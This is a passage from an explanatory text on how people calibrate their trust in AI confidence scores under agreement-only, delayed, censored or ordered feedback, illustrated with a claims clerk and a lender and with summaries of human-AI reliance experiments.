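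Learning from agreement is therefore slow. By the earlier sample-size formula, the clerk would need about 126 claims to tell a 60% accurate AI from a 90% accurate one if she counted agreements, and about 11 if she knew the outcomes.

It's also easy to mistake agreement for accuracy. This is what the clerk would see with her own overconfident AI:

| Score shown | AI's accuracy | Agreement with the clerk |
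|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% | 66% |

If she used how often the AI agreed with her to estimate its accuracy, she would think it was right 56% of the time overall instead of 64%. She would also think its accuracy rose by only 16 points from the lowest score to the highest, when it rises by 40. So she would correctly decide that the scores were too high, but would trust the AI too little and pay too little attention to differences between scores. Even a perfectly calibrated AI would seem overconfident to her, because the answers it gave with 80% confidence would match hers only 62% of the time.

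She could avoid this by solving the formula for the AI's accuracy, a, which gives (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1). She would then correctly infer from 66% agreement that the AI is 90% accurate. But she needs to know her own accuracy, h, to do this, and without outcomes she is likely to get that wrong too. If she believed she was right 90% of the time, she would infer from the same 66% agreement that the AI is only 70% accurate.

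In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people judge advisers with an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic", which is more refined than counting agreements. A person treats her own confidence as an estimate of the missing outcome. If she is 95% sure of her answer, she takes an adviser who agrees to be 95% likely to be right and one who disagrees to be 5% likely. If she is 55% sure, the figures are 55% and 45%, so agreement hardly affects her opinion of the adviser. Over many decisions, she combines these estimates into a view of how good the adviser is.

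The clerk can tell the two AIs apart sooner if she takes her own confidence into account. Suppose she feels sure on half the claims and is 90% accurate on them, and guesses on the rest, so her overall accuracy is still 70%. On the claims she is sure about, the AI that is 90% accurate agrees with her 82% of the time, and the one that is 60% accurate agrees 58% of the time. She would need about 24 such claims to tell them apart, or 48 claims in all, instead of the 126 she would need if she ignored her confidence. This works only if she is more accurate when she feels sure and the AI is equally accurate on both kinds of claim.

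### Learning about advisers without outcomes

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with fictitious human advisers. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep participants right about 71% of the time. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, then heard one of four advisers agree or disagree, either confidently or hesitantly. They could then revise their answer and their confidence. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others received no feedback on individual trials.

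Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was never wrong when he sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to his accuracy. All four sounded sure equally often, so the advisers within a pair differed in discrimination but not in overall confidence.

Participants were more influenced by the accurate advisers and by those whose confidence was informative. Both effects also appeared among people without feedback, although their accurate advisers would have agreed with them only slightly more often than their inaccurate ones (about 62% versus 54% of the time). The effects were not reliably smaller than among people with feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. When people without feedback rated the advisers' competence directly, the differences were in the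 same direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

Participants who received feedback reliably gave extra weight to confident advice when an adviser's confidence was informative. Those without feedback showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to be reliable. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can learn which adviser to follow without outcomes, but only weak evidence that they can learn how informative an adviser's confidence is, which is more relevant to confidence scores.

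### When the adviser makes the same mistakes

The agreement formula assumes that the clerk and the AI make their errors independently. They may not, for example if the AI learned from past decisions in her own office, or if both find the same clause misleading. If c is the covariance between the clerk being right and the AI being right, agreement rises by twice that amount:

$$\text{agreement}=ha+(1-h)(1-a)+2c$$

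With the clerk still at 70% accuracy, suppose an AI is right on 60% of claims, all of which she also gets right. They are then both right on 60% of claims and both wrong on 30%, so they agree on 90%. An AI with 90% accuracy can agree with her on at most 80% of claims, and it agrees on only 60% if all its errors fall on claims that she gets right. If she judged the AIs by agreement, she would prefer the less accurate one, even though the other could correct all of her mistakes.

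The second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, with another 46 people, varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. In each pair, one agreed with the participant on about 80% of trials and the other on about 60%. To make this possible, the less accurate adviser who agreed more often agreed with five out of six of the participant's mistakes, while the more accurate adviser who agreed less often agreed with only one in six.

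Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings. Accurate advisers did influence their decisions somewhat more than inaccurate ones, though agreement had the larger effect. The greater influence of accurate advisers fits the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, because people usually make mistakes when they feel unsure, and an adviser gains little trust by agreeing with them at those times.

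When participants received feedback, the advisers' accuracy became the main influence on ratings and decisions. But participants still preferred advisers who agreed with them, even when another adviser was just as accurate. Showing the clerk every ruling would therefore reduce the appeal of an AI that agrees with her, but might not remove it.

In the third experiment, all three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often, so counting agreements would not distinguish them. When the participant had the correct answer, one adviser agreed more often if the participant was confident, another agreed more often if the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often in both cases. Among the 23 people without feedback, the adviser who favored their confident answers had the highest ratings and the most influence. He was reliably ahead of the third adviser,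 but not of the one who favored their unsure answers. The heuristic predicts that the adviser who favored unsure answers would rank last, but he did not.

The 25 people with feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who supported their correct answers when they were unsure. They now gave the lowest ratings to the adviser who supported their confident answers, reliably below the first, and rated the neutral adviser in between. This preference is sensible because people gain little from hearing that they are right when they already know it. Without outcomes, people can tell whether an adviser agrees with them but have trouble seeing whether he knows something they don't.

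Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated larger groups in which some agents leaned towards one answer and some towards the other, though both kinds were equally accurate. When agents rarely learned the outcomes, they came to trust those who shared their leaning. If they also chose whom to consult based on trust, the two camps kept their opposite leanings. Both camps reached an accurate view when they learned outcomes regularly. A clerk who could choose among several AIs might also settle on the one that shares her mistakes, and its agreement would make her more confident in those mistakes. All of this evidence comes from human or simulated advisers, and people may judge an AI's disagreement differently.

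### When the AI changes the user's own confidence

The agreement-in-confidence heuristic depends on users' confidence in their own answers, which can change when they work with an AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to use details such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and each time said how sure they were before seeing any advice. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence score of 80.4%, while participants' own predictions were right 64% of the time.

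The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to learn immediately after each prediction whether it was right. In the stage with the AI, these participants also learned whether the AI was right. The others learned only their overall accuracy, at the end of all three stages.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's once they began to see its scores. Without immediate feedback, the gap shrank by about half a standard deviation, and most of this change remained when people went back to working alone. With feedback, the gap shrank by about a third of a standard deviation, and by the final stage it was not reliably different from its starting size. The paper attributes this difference to outcomes drawing people's confidence towards their own accuracy, which was well below the AI's confidence.

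Although the AI's confidence was a good guide to its own accuracy, it didn't reflect how accurate the participants were. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than it was, so moving any closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Participants' accuracy didn't change reliably from stage to stage, so no improvement justified their added confidence.

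Every participant worked with an AI, so some of the change could have come from practice with the task. The difference between people with and without feedback is better evidence because feedback was assigned randomly, but that difference was small. The study measured people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, so it can't show whether seeing outcomes made their trust in the AI more accurate over time.

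How sure people are of themselves also affects whether they take advice. Among the 90 participants who could use the AI's advice to revise their predictions, those whose confidence in themselves was less well calibrated were more likely to miss a correction from the AI (a correlation of 0.34) and had lower final accuracy (−0.22). These correlations are modest and don't establish cause. An AI with high scores might make the clerk surer of her own reading of a policy, and so less willing to accept the AI's answer when it disagrees. Ma and colleagues found that calibrating people's confidence in themselves improved their decisions with an AI, which suggests that the clerk needs to know how good she is before she can compare the AI with herself.

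### Delayed outcomes and misplaced blame

Until the first ruling arrives, a clerk with delayed outcomes is no better off than one with none. If rulings take 20 working days and she checks 20 claims a day, she will have handled 400 claims before she receives any outcome. She needs about 95 outcomes to tell that her AI's scores are too high overall, so she would find out after nearly 500 claims, or about five weeks. With immediate rulings, she would find out within a week.

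By the time a ruling comes, she may have forgotten the score that went with the claim, or may confuse it with the score on a similar claim. If she connects half the rulings with the wrong claims, chosen at random, her estimate for each score will be halfway between the AI's real accuracy at that score and its overall accuracy of 64%. She would expect answers marked 60%, 80% and 100% to be right 57%, 64.5% and 77% of the time, when the real figures are 50%, 65% and 90%. Her estimate of the AI's overall accuracy would still be correct, because every ruling counts once. But she would see only half the real difference between high and low scores, so she would trust the lowest scores too much and the highest too little.

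Delay can also make her correct the same mistake several times. In the earlier error-correction example, she believed that answers marked 80% were right 80% of the time, the true figure was 65%, and her learning rate was 0.1. Suppose she accepts 20 such answers before the first ruling on any of them. As the rulings arrive, she might compare each one with the 80% she expected when she accepted the answer. Each ruling would then lower her belief by an average of 1.5 points, leaving it at 50% after all 20. If she had compared each ruling with her current belief instead, she would have ended at about 67%. The first method may feel natural because she remembers being sure about those claims, but it ignores that she has already become more sceptical.

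Both examples are predictions from a simple learning rule and some assumptions about memory. Real clerks may forget in less orderly ways or notice that they have overreacted.

People can blame themselves for an AI's mistakes even when they learn the outcome promptly. *As Confidence Aligns* describes an earlier experiment by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which people worked with an AI that showed no confidence scores. When the AI became less accurate, its bad advice caused more wrong joint decisions, and the feedback on those decisions lowered people's confidence in their own ability. Someone who reacts like this could keep relying on an AI that has started to fail.

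The feedback in the city-photo experiment could have caused a similar confusion. After each practice photo, participants learned whether their final answer was right, but not whether the AI's was. There were three cities to choose from, so a participant who rejected the AI's answer and was wrong couldn't tell whether the AI had been right or had picked the other wrong city. The income experiment avoided this by giving separate feedback on the person's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision.

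A long delay makes this confusion more likely. If the clerk learns in March that the office wrongly paid a claim in January, she may not remember whether she followed the AI, overruled it or independently reached the same answer. The students who rated companies' credit with an AI had a milder form of this problem, because they learned how well they had done only at the end of each session.

The office could solve much of the problem by having its software store the clerk's first answer, the AI's answer and the score, then show them next to the ruling, however late it came. Delay by itself doesn't seem to prevent learning when the information is complete. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made most of their improvement after a single summary, which they received only after answering 200 questions.

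## Seeing outcomes for only some decisions

A lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only if she grants the loan. An employer likewise never learns how the candidates she turns down would have performed. This is censored feedback, in which people see outcomes for only some of their decisions, and their own choices determine which. The lender still sees plenty of outcomes, so unlike the clerk whose rulings stopped altogether, she may not notice that any are missing.

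### A high success rate from a weak score

Suppose she receives 200 applications a month and has money for 50 loans. She gives them to the applicants with the highest AI scores, and 75% repay. Of all the applicants, 70% would have repaid. After two months, the full picture is:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Loan refused | 205 | 95 | 300 |
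| All applicants | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The lender sees only the top row, where three out of four borrowers repaid, so she concludes that the score works well. But if she had chosen the 100 borrowers at random, about 70 would have repaid, so the score raised the repayment rate by only five percentage points. Of the people she refused, 68% would also have repaid.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), an article on why people stay confident in judgments that are not very accurate. They used Kahneman and Tversky's term for such misplaced confidence, the illusion of validity. The success rate among accepted cases depends on how good the judgment is, but also on how many cases would have succeeded anyway and how many the person accepts. For a yes-or-no decision, the relation is:

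$$\text{success rate}=p+\varphi\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-s)}{s}}$$

Here p is the share of all applicants who would succeed, s is the share accepted, and φ is the correlation between being accepted and succeeding. In the lender's case, p is 0.70, s is 0.25 and φ is only 0.063. If φ were zero, she would still see 70% of her loans repaid. If only 20% of applicants would repay, the same φ would mean that 24% of her loans were repaid, and she would probably think the score worthless.

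What the lender does after granting a loan can also help cause the repayment that the score seems to have predicted. If the lender sends reminders and reschedules missed payments, more borrowers will repay, however accurate the score was. Einhorn and Hogarth made the same point about other selection decisions, where being chosen brings its own advantages.

More experience of this kind won't correct her. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, people's confidence in their judgment depends on how often outcomes seem to confirm or contradict it and on how important those outcomes are to them. With three successes for every failure, her confidence would grow. To find out what the score adds, she would have to lend to some applicants without regard to it and compare them with those she approved using it. Even then, she would need about 1,250 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference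 between success rates of 75% and 70%.

### Which errors come to light

Censoring also affects what she can learn about the individual scores. Suppose each score is the AI's confidence that the applicant will repay, and she lends to anyone above 50%. At first she takes the scores at face value, and she learns about each score separately by error correction. The rule from the earlier examples needs one more term, a, which is 1 if she grants the loan and 0 if she refuses:

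$$V_{\text{new}}=V_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,a\,(\lambda-V_{\text{old}})$$

When a is 0, nothing changes. Her beliefs about four possible scores would then develop like this:

| Score | Real chance of repaying | What she does | Where her belief ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | Keeps lending | Around 60% |
| 80% | 30% | Lends, then stops | Just under 50% |
| 40% | 70% | Never lends | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | Never lends | 40% |

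She discovers that the 80% scores are too high because she acts on them and people default. She never discovers that 70% of the applicants marked 40% would have repaid. Overconfidence above her cut-off can therefore correct itself, at least far enough to stop her lending, while underconfidence below it persists. (The last row is an uncorrected error too, but a harmless one, since she is right to refuse those applicants.)

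Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organisations can look averse to risk and change simply because they repeat what has worked and stop trying what hasn't. This can happen even with an accurate score. If a score is truly worth 60%, the lender's belief about it will keep fluctuating, as the clerk's did, and sooner or later a run of defaults will push that belief below 50%. After that, the lender sees no new outcomes that could raise it again.

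The lender doesn't have to stop lending completely for this to happen. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who merely choose an option less often when they think it is inferior. If she grants one in twenty of the applications marked 40%, she will eventually correct her belief about those scores, but far more slowly than her belief about the 80% scores.

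The asymmetry depends on several conditions, and it can disappear or even reverse when they don't hold.

In the simplest case, users learn whether advice they rejected was right. In *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper on trust and reliance, people make an initial decision, see the AI's advice and decide again. They then learn whether their final decision and the AI's prediction were correct, even if they didn't follow the advice. The insurance clerk who receives a ruling on every claim is in the same position.

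She can also apply what she learns from high scores to low ones. In Li and Steyvers's model, one baseline trust applies to the whole scale. Suppose the lender's AI is underconfident by the same amount in log-odds everywhere, so that applicants marked 40% repay 70% of the time and those marked 60% repay 84% of the time. She lends to applicants marked 60%, sees them repay more often than she expected, and her baseline trust rises. By the time she has made about a third of the full correction, she reads a 40% score as a better than even chance of repayment and starts lending at that level too. She fails to correct for the underconfidence only if she treats each score separately or if the AI is underconfident only at scores where she doesn't lend. But if applicants with the highest scores repay less often than she expected, she may also lose trust in accurate scores just above 50%, stop lending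 at those scores, and no longer see their outcomes.

Overconfidence can also go unnoticed if the user combines the score with her own judgment. Suppose the supervisor now rules only on claims where the clerk accepted the AI's answer. On claims marked 80%, the AI is right 65% of the time and the clerk's own reading is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If she accepts the AI's answer only when it matches her reading, the two agree on 56% of these claims, and the AI is right on:

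$$\frac{0.70\times0.65}{0.70\times0.65+0.30\times0.35}=81\%$$

The rulings she sees would make the score look almost perfectly accurate. She never hears about the claims on which she and the AI disagree, and on those the AI is right only 44% of the time. If she later relied on the 81% to settle a disagreement, she would follow the AI when her own reading was more likely to be right.

In some jobs, the missing outcomes are those of acceptances. A claimant the office wrongly refuses may appeal, but one it wrongly pays is unlikely to complain. The clerk would then hear about the AI's mistaken refusals but almost never about its mistaken payments, so the AI could remain overconfident about payments for years without her knowing.

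### How people fill in missing outcomes

People may fill in an outcome they don't see, whereas the error-correction rule assumes that a missing outcome has no effect on what they learn. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) trained people with selective, biased feedback and found that, contrary to a common worry, it didn't impair their performance. Besides recording the outcomes they saw, people had partly reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task.

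*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) tested that idea in three experiments. In some conditions, whether participants received feedback depended on their decision, as it does for the lender. In others, it depended on the outcome itself, as it does when only refused claimants appeal. The analysis used a model in which people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember, so what they store when they see no outcome affects their later judgments. The results supported the view that they store whichever outcome they think most likely.

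Storing the most likely outcome is different from storing a probability. Suppose the lender once made ten loans to applicants marked 40%, and four repaid. She then refuses the next 40 applicants with that score, thinks each would probably have defaulted, and remembers each as a default. She now remembers four repayments in 50, or 8%, although about 16 of the 40 would have repaid if the score was accurate. She has become more pessimistic without any new evidence. A doctoral thesis, *Human Rationality Observing or Inferring Reality*, reports a bias in this direction. It finds that when people's own choices limit what they see, storing inferred cases leads them to underestimate how often the cases they are looking for occur.

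This doesn't necessarily hurt her decisions. At a cut-off of 50%, she refuses the applicant whether she puts his chances of repaying at 40% or 8%. Filling in the missing outcomes may even help if the refused applicants are mostly bad risks, because someone who remembered only her successful loans might conclude that almost everyone repays. The inflated certainty does hurt her decisions if the low scores were too low to begin with, or if she later gets a reason to lower her cut-off.

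*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared full feedback with partial feedback, given only after positive decisions such as hiring someone. The share of good cases was 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the condition. Full feedback produced the best performance, but the difference was small after 300 learning trials. People with partial feedback generally accepted fewer cases than people with full feedback. When only 20% of cases were good, they eventually accepted about as many, but took longer to reach that level.

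Filling in would explain this pattern. Someone who remembers every rejected case as bad will often be wrong when 80% of cases are good, and so become too cautious, but she will usually be right when only 20% are good. But Stewart and colleagues found only partial support for constructivist coding. Their simulations suggest a closely related explanation, that people were too confident in their decisions when they got no feedback.

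Seeing only some outcomes impaired learning more clearly in a 2004 study by Fazio, Eiser and Shook, *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*. People played a computer game in which beans of different shapes and markings either helped or harmed them, and they saw a bean's effect only if they chose to eat it. They learned the harmful beans better than the helpful ones, because eating a bean they wrongly thought was safe soon corrected the mistake, but they didn't find out when they had avoided a good one. The difference disappeared when the game revealed the value of every bean, eaten or not.

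These results don't really conflict. Overall performance can look nearly normal even when the remaining mistakes fall on one side, as Stewart and colleagues found when good cases were common. A researcher who measured only the percentage of correct decisions could miss the problem.

### Learning traps

Sometimes the false belief is about which features matter. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. They used simulations and experiments to study a trap that arises from selective attention, which normally helps people learn by letting them ignore irrelevant details.

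Suppose the lender's applicants fall into four equal groups by score (high or low) and type of work (salaried or self-employed). Only self-employed applicants with low scores default. She tries a few applicants with low scores, some of them default, and she concludes that applicants with low scores are bad risks. She then lends only to people with high scores, all of whom repay. Her rule is wrong for salaried applicants with low scores, who are a quarter of the total, but every outcome she now sees is consistent with it. She has also stopped paying attention to the type of work, so even an occasional loan to a salaried applicant with a low score might not teach her the right rule.

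Rich and Gureckis found that people readily fell into this kind of trap, even when the experiment included measures that should have made it less likely. Liu et al. (2025) note that in several studies people stayed in the trap despite many chances to try the options that would have disproved their simple rule, and that they earned substantially less as a result.

For someone using an AI, the simple rule might be "ignore anything below 60%". This rule is easier to remember than one that combines the score with the type of case, and displaying the score prominently may encourage people to use it. This is speculation, because the experiments used features of objects, not confidence scores.

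Hardly anyone has studied censored feedback with AI advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision making, of which only six gave people any outcome feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, gave no explicit feedback and left it to future work. There appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people see an AI's confidence scores but learn the outcomes only of answers they accept. This section's predictions about confidence scores are therefore inferred from arithmetic and from experiments with other cues. I expect the basic asymmetry to carry over, because it follows from which outcomes are missing, but it's uncertain how much people would reduce it by generalising from high scores to low ones.

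### Getting the missing outcomes

The lender can test the low scores by making some loans that she expects to lose money on. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $100, so her cut-off is 50%. If the 40% scores are accurate, each loan to an applicant with that score loses $20 on average. By the earlier sample-size formula, she would need about 20 loans to tell a true repayment rate of 70% from one of 40%, so the trial would cost about $400. If the true rate is 70%, the 20 loans earn about $800, and lending to the next 80 such applicants earns about another $3,200. If she expects 100 of these applicants over the year, the trial is worth making even if she thinks there is only a one-in-eight chance that the true rate is 70%.

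Experimenting is harder to justify with real loans. A default usually costs far more than a repaid loan earns, which raises the lender's cut-off for approval and makes each trial more expensive. Defaulting also hurts the borrower. A doctor can't give treatments she thinks are wrong just to find out how good an AI's low-confidence advice is.

Adults may explore too little even when it's safe. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap. They also learned the task's true structure better, although they could lose rewards by exploring. An office might therefore do better to fix the number of trial cases in advance than to let its staff decide. It should also choose the cases at random. If the lender picked the low-scored applicants who impressed her, their repayments would reflect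 her judgment as well as the AI's.

Auditing is easier when someone can check an answer without acting on it. Suppose the clerk overrules every answer marked 60%, which is eight claims a day, and these answers are right 75% of the time. The supervisor would need to rule on about 78 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that the score is too low. This would take nearly five months if he checked one in ten, or about eight weeks if he checked one in four, which would add two rulings a day.

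The office must then weight each audited claim by the number of rejected claims it represents. Suppose the clerk has accepted 60 of 100 answers at some score, and 48 of those were right. The supervisor audits four of the 40 she rejected and finds that two were right. Adding up the known outcomes gives 50 out of 64, or 78%. But each audited claim represents ten rejected ones, so the better estimate is 48 + 20 out of 100, or 68%. With only four audited claims, this estimate is very rough, but it is not biased towards the answers she accepted.

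The experiment by Stewart and colleagues offers some indirect support for audits. Some participants got partial feedback, while others got feedback only after they accepted a case. When half or more of the cases were good, partial feedback was nearly as good as full feedback, but people who got feedback only after acceptances accepted too few cases. When only 20% were good, people with partial feedback learned more slowly and still seemed to be improving after 500 trials. If the gaps in their feedback were unrelated to their choices, as they would be in a random audit, which outcomes are missing may matter more than how many.

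Missing outcomes are sometimes recorded elsewhere. For example, credit records may show that an applicant the lender refused repaid a loan from another bank. The lender should treat such records with caution, because the other bank also chose its borrowers, perhaps for good reasons she can't see, and may have offered easier terms.

In criminal courts, the missing outcome may not exist. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of them, and nobody can observe how those people would have behaved if released without it. The researchers call this the selective labels problem. Their solution was to show the judge a risk assessment tool's recommendation in randomly selected cases.

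The same method would let the lender find out whether the scores improve her decisions, without making any loans she didn't want to make. She sees the scores for a random half of her applications. Her mistakes in each half are the good applicants she refused plus the bad ones she accepted, or:

$$\text{mistakes}=\text{would repay}-\text{granted and repaid}+\text{granted and defaulted}$$

She doesn't know how many applicants would have repaid, but random selection makes that number about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when she compares them. Suppose she grants loans to 50 of the 200 applicants in each half. With scores, 38 borrowers repay and 12 default, compared with 35 and 15 without them. She has made about six fewer mistakes with the scores, even though she can't tell how many she made in either half.

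In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible, but showing it didn't significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions. An office can use a comparison like this to judge whether a score is worth showing. The lender still can't learn from it what a 40% score means, because she refuses those applicants in both halves of the comparison.

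## How early successes and errors shape later reliance

Even a user who sees every outcome may be influenced by the order of the outcomes. Suppose two clerks each check ten answers from the same AI, five right and five wrong. One clerk sees the errors first, and the other sees the successes first. If they average what they have seen, both will conclude that the AI is right half the time.

Under error correction, the order of outcomes matters because recent ones count most. If a clerk starts with a belief of 0.50 and has a learning rate of 0.2, her belief falls to 0.16 after five errors, then rises to 0.73 after five successes. If the successes come first, it ends at 0.27. A bad start would fade within a few claims, so a lasting first impression needs another cause.

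### Why a bad start might last

Perhaps she pays less attention as the work becomes routine. If her learning rate starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 30% with each outcome, the early outcomes influence her most. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people revised their beliefs slightly more often at the start of a task, which is weak evidence for this pattern.

Earlier outcomes may also affect how she interprets later ones. After five errors, she might think the AI got a claim right only because it was easy, and take another wrong answer as confirmation that the AI is unreliable. Suppose her learning rate is 0.2 for outcomes that fit her current view of the AI and 0.05 for outcomes that contradict it. She would then need 11 right answers in a row to bring her belief back above 0.50, compared with three if her rate were 0.2 for both.

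| Kind of learner | Five errors, then five successes | Five successes, then five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant learning rate | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Fading attention | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Discounts contrary outcomes | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Finally, she may use the AI less after a bad start and, like the lender, miss the outcomes that would have changed her mind.

An experimenter can tell these causes apart. Showing people the outcome of every answer rules out avoidance. Someone whose attention has faded should barely notice that the AI has improved, while someone who discounts contrary outcomes may notice the improvement and still not trust it.

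### When early or late evidence dominates

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, who had earlier analysed the lender's problem, published a general model of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief S between 0 and 1 and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence, whose strength s runs from −1 to +1:

$$S_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}S+\beta\,(1-S)\,s & \text{if } s>0\\[2pt] S+\alpha\,S\,s & \text{if } s\le 0\end{cases}$$

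α and β are her sensitivities to unfavourable and favourable evidence. If a right answer from an AI counts as +1, a wrong one as −1, and both sensitivities equal the learning rate, this is exactly the error-correction rule.

*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model's contrast effect, in which a strong belief falls more than a weak one after unfavourable evidence and rises less after favourable evidence. This is why a wrong answer moved the clerk's belief about 80% scores further than a right one did. When favourable and unfavourable evidence are mixed, the latest evidence therefore has the most influence. When all the evidence points the same way, its order makes no difference, because each piece shrinks the remaining distance to 0 or 1 by its own fraction, and fractions can be multiplied in any order.

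*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. When the evidence was mixed, recent evidence outweighed earlier evidence, and the effect was stronger when the pieces differed more in value. It remained even after training meant to help people understand the task.

Hogarth and Einhorn expected early evidence to dominate in two situations. In a long series, people tire and become less sensitive to new evidence. In a short, simple series where people give only one judgment at the end, they may form a view from the first items and then adjust it once for the rest. A clerk who decides after each answer should therefore be more influenced by recent outcomes, at least at first. If her manager asks her at the end of the week how good the AI is, her answer may depend more on Monday's outcomes.

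Recent events also influence people's predictions in simple tasks. In the experiment reported in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, people predicted random events whose probability stayed the same. Their predictions kept fluctuating and leaned towards what had just happened, whereas the predictions of a learner who combined all the evidence would have stabilised.

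### Experiments that put the errors first or last

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) provides the best evidence that first impressions of an AI can last. The researchers simulated an image classifier that named insects and other arthropods and highlighted the parts of each photo that supported its answer, but showed no confidence scores. All participants reviewed the same 40 photos, but in different orders. The classifier labelled 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly, and some participants saw all the correct labels first while others saw all the incorrect ones first.

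About half of the 111 people in the analysis had at least a year of university courses in entomology. The rest were mostly computing students who knew little about insects. Nobody told the participants which labels were right, so they had to judge for themselves. They rated their trust after every five photos and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

The order of correct and incorrect labels strongly affected the experts' trust. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly. Average trust over the session was reliably higher in the correct-first group.

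That average is weak evidence of a lasting impression, though. Someone who kept an exact running count of the classifier's accuracy would have given estimates averaging 80% over the eight rating points if the correct labels came first and 17% if the errors came first, but would have finished at 47.5% in both cases. The final estimates are more informative because by then everyone had seen the same photos. Experts who had seen the correct labels first gave reliably higher final estimates than those who had seen the errors first, which is the opposite of what a constant learning rate predicts.

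Of the 27 experts who saw the errors first, only eight wrote afterwards that their trust had risen, although the classifier had improved. Eleven expressed strong distrust and five said their trust had fallen. One of the 27 wrote that they had noticed the improvement but by then no longer trusted the classifier. That comment fits discounting better than fading attention as an explanation, though it came from one person. Avoidance can't explain the result, since everyone had to review every photo.

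The order made no reliable difference to the novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both conditions. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices couldn't recognise the errors. A novice who learned the right answer after each photo might have formed a first impression too. The insurance clerk is more like the experts because she can read a policy for herself. A run of obvious mistakes in her first week could affect her even without rulings.

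In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) studied 201 people over three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and finding it earned them a 25-pence bonus. They could check every house themselves or ask a simulated system, which gave no confidence score. The system's suggestions were either all right or all wrong within a session, and eight groups of 24 to 26 people covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions. Participants rated their trust in the system at the end of each session.

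Among the groups that had one good session, average trust over the three ratings was reliably higher when that session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter, but averaging the ratings has the same flaw here. Someone who kept an exact count would average 61% if the good session came first and 11% if it came last.

With two good sessions and one bad one, the same calculation gives 89% if the bad session comes last and 39% if it comes first, but trust in these groups didn't differ reliably. When the bad session came first, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, so participants recovered from a bad start given enough good advice.

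A comparison within the third session avoids the problem with averages. One group had a good session followed by a bad one, another had the reverse, and the system was right for both in the third. Of those who opened its suggestion, 71% in the good-first group submitted it in the first search and 93% in the second, compared with 53% and 72% in the bad-first group. The difference is consistent with a lasting first impression, but only 14 to 18 people in each group opened the suggestion, so it could easily be due to chance. People in the bad-first group were also slightly more likely to open it.

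The study gives mixed evidence on whether wrong suggestions lead people to avoid the system. In the group that only ever received wrong suggestions, the share of people who consulted the system fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. But another group had the same experience until the start of the third session, when 63% of its members consulted the system, compared with 33% in the first group, so some of the difference must be chance. In the two groups together, the number of people who consulted the system fell modestly, from 30 of 48 in the first search to 23 of 48 at the start of the third session, after four wrong suggestions.

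Research on robots also suggests that early failures matter more than later ones. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) varied when the robot became unreliable during a session. These drops in reliability affected people's trust and when they switched between the robot's autonomy levels. But trust was more closely tied to people's own actions than to the robot's performance, so someone who blames her own driving for a collision may learn little about the robot.

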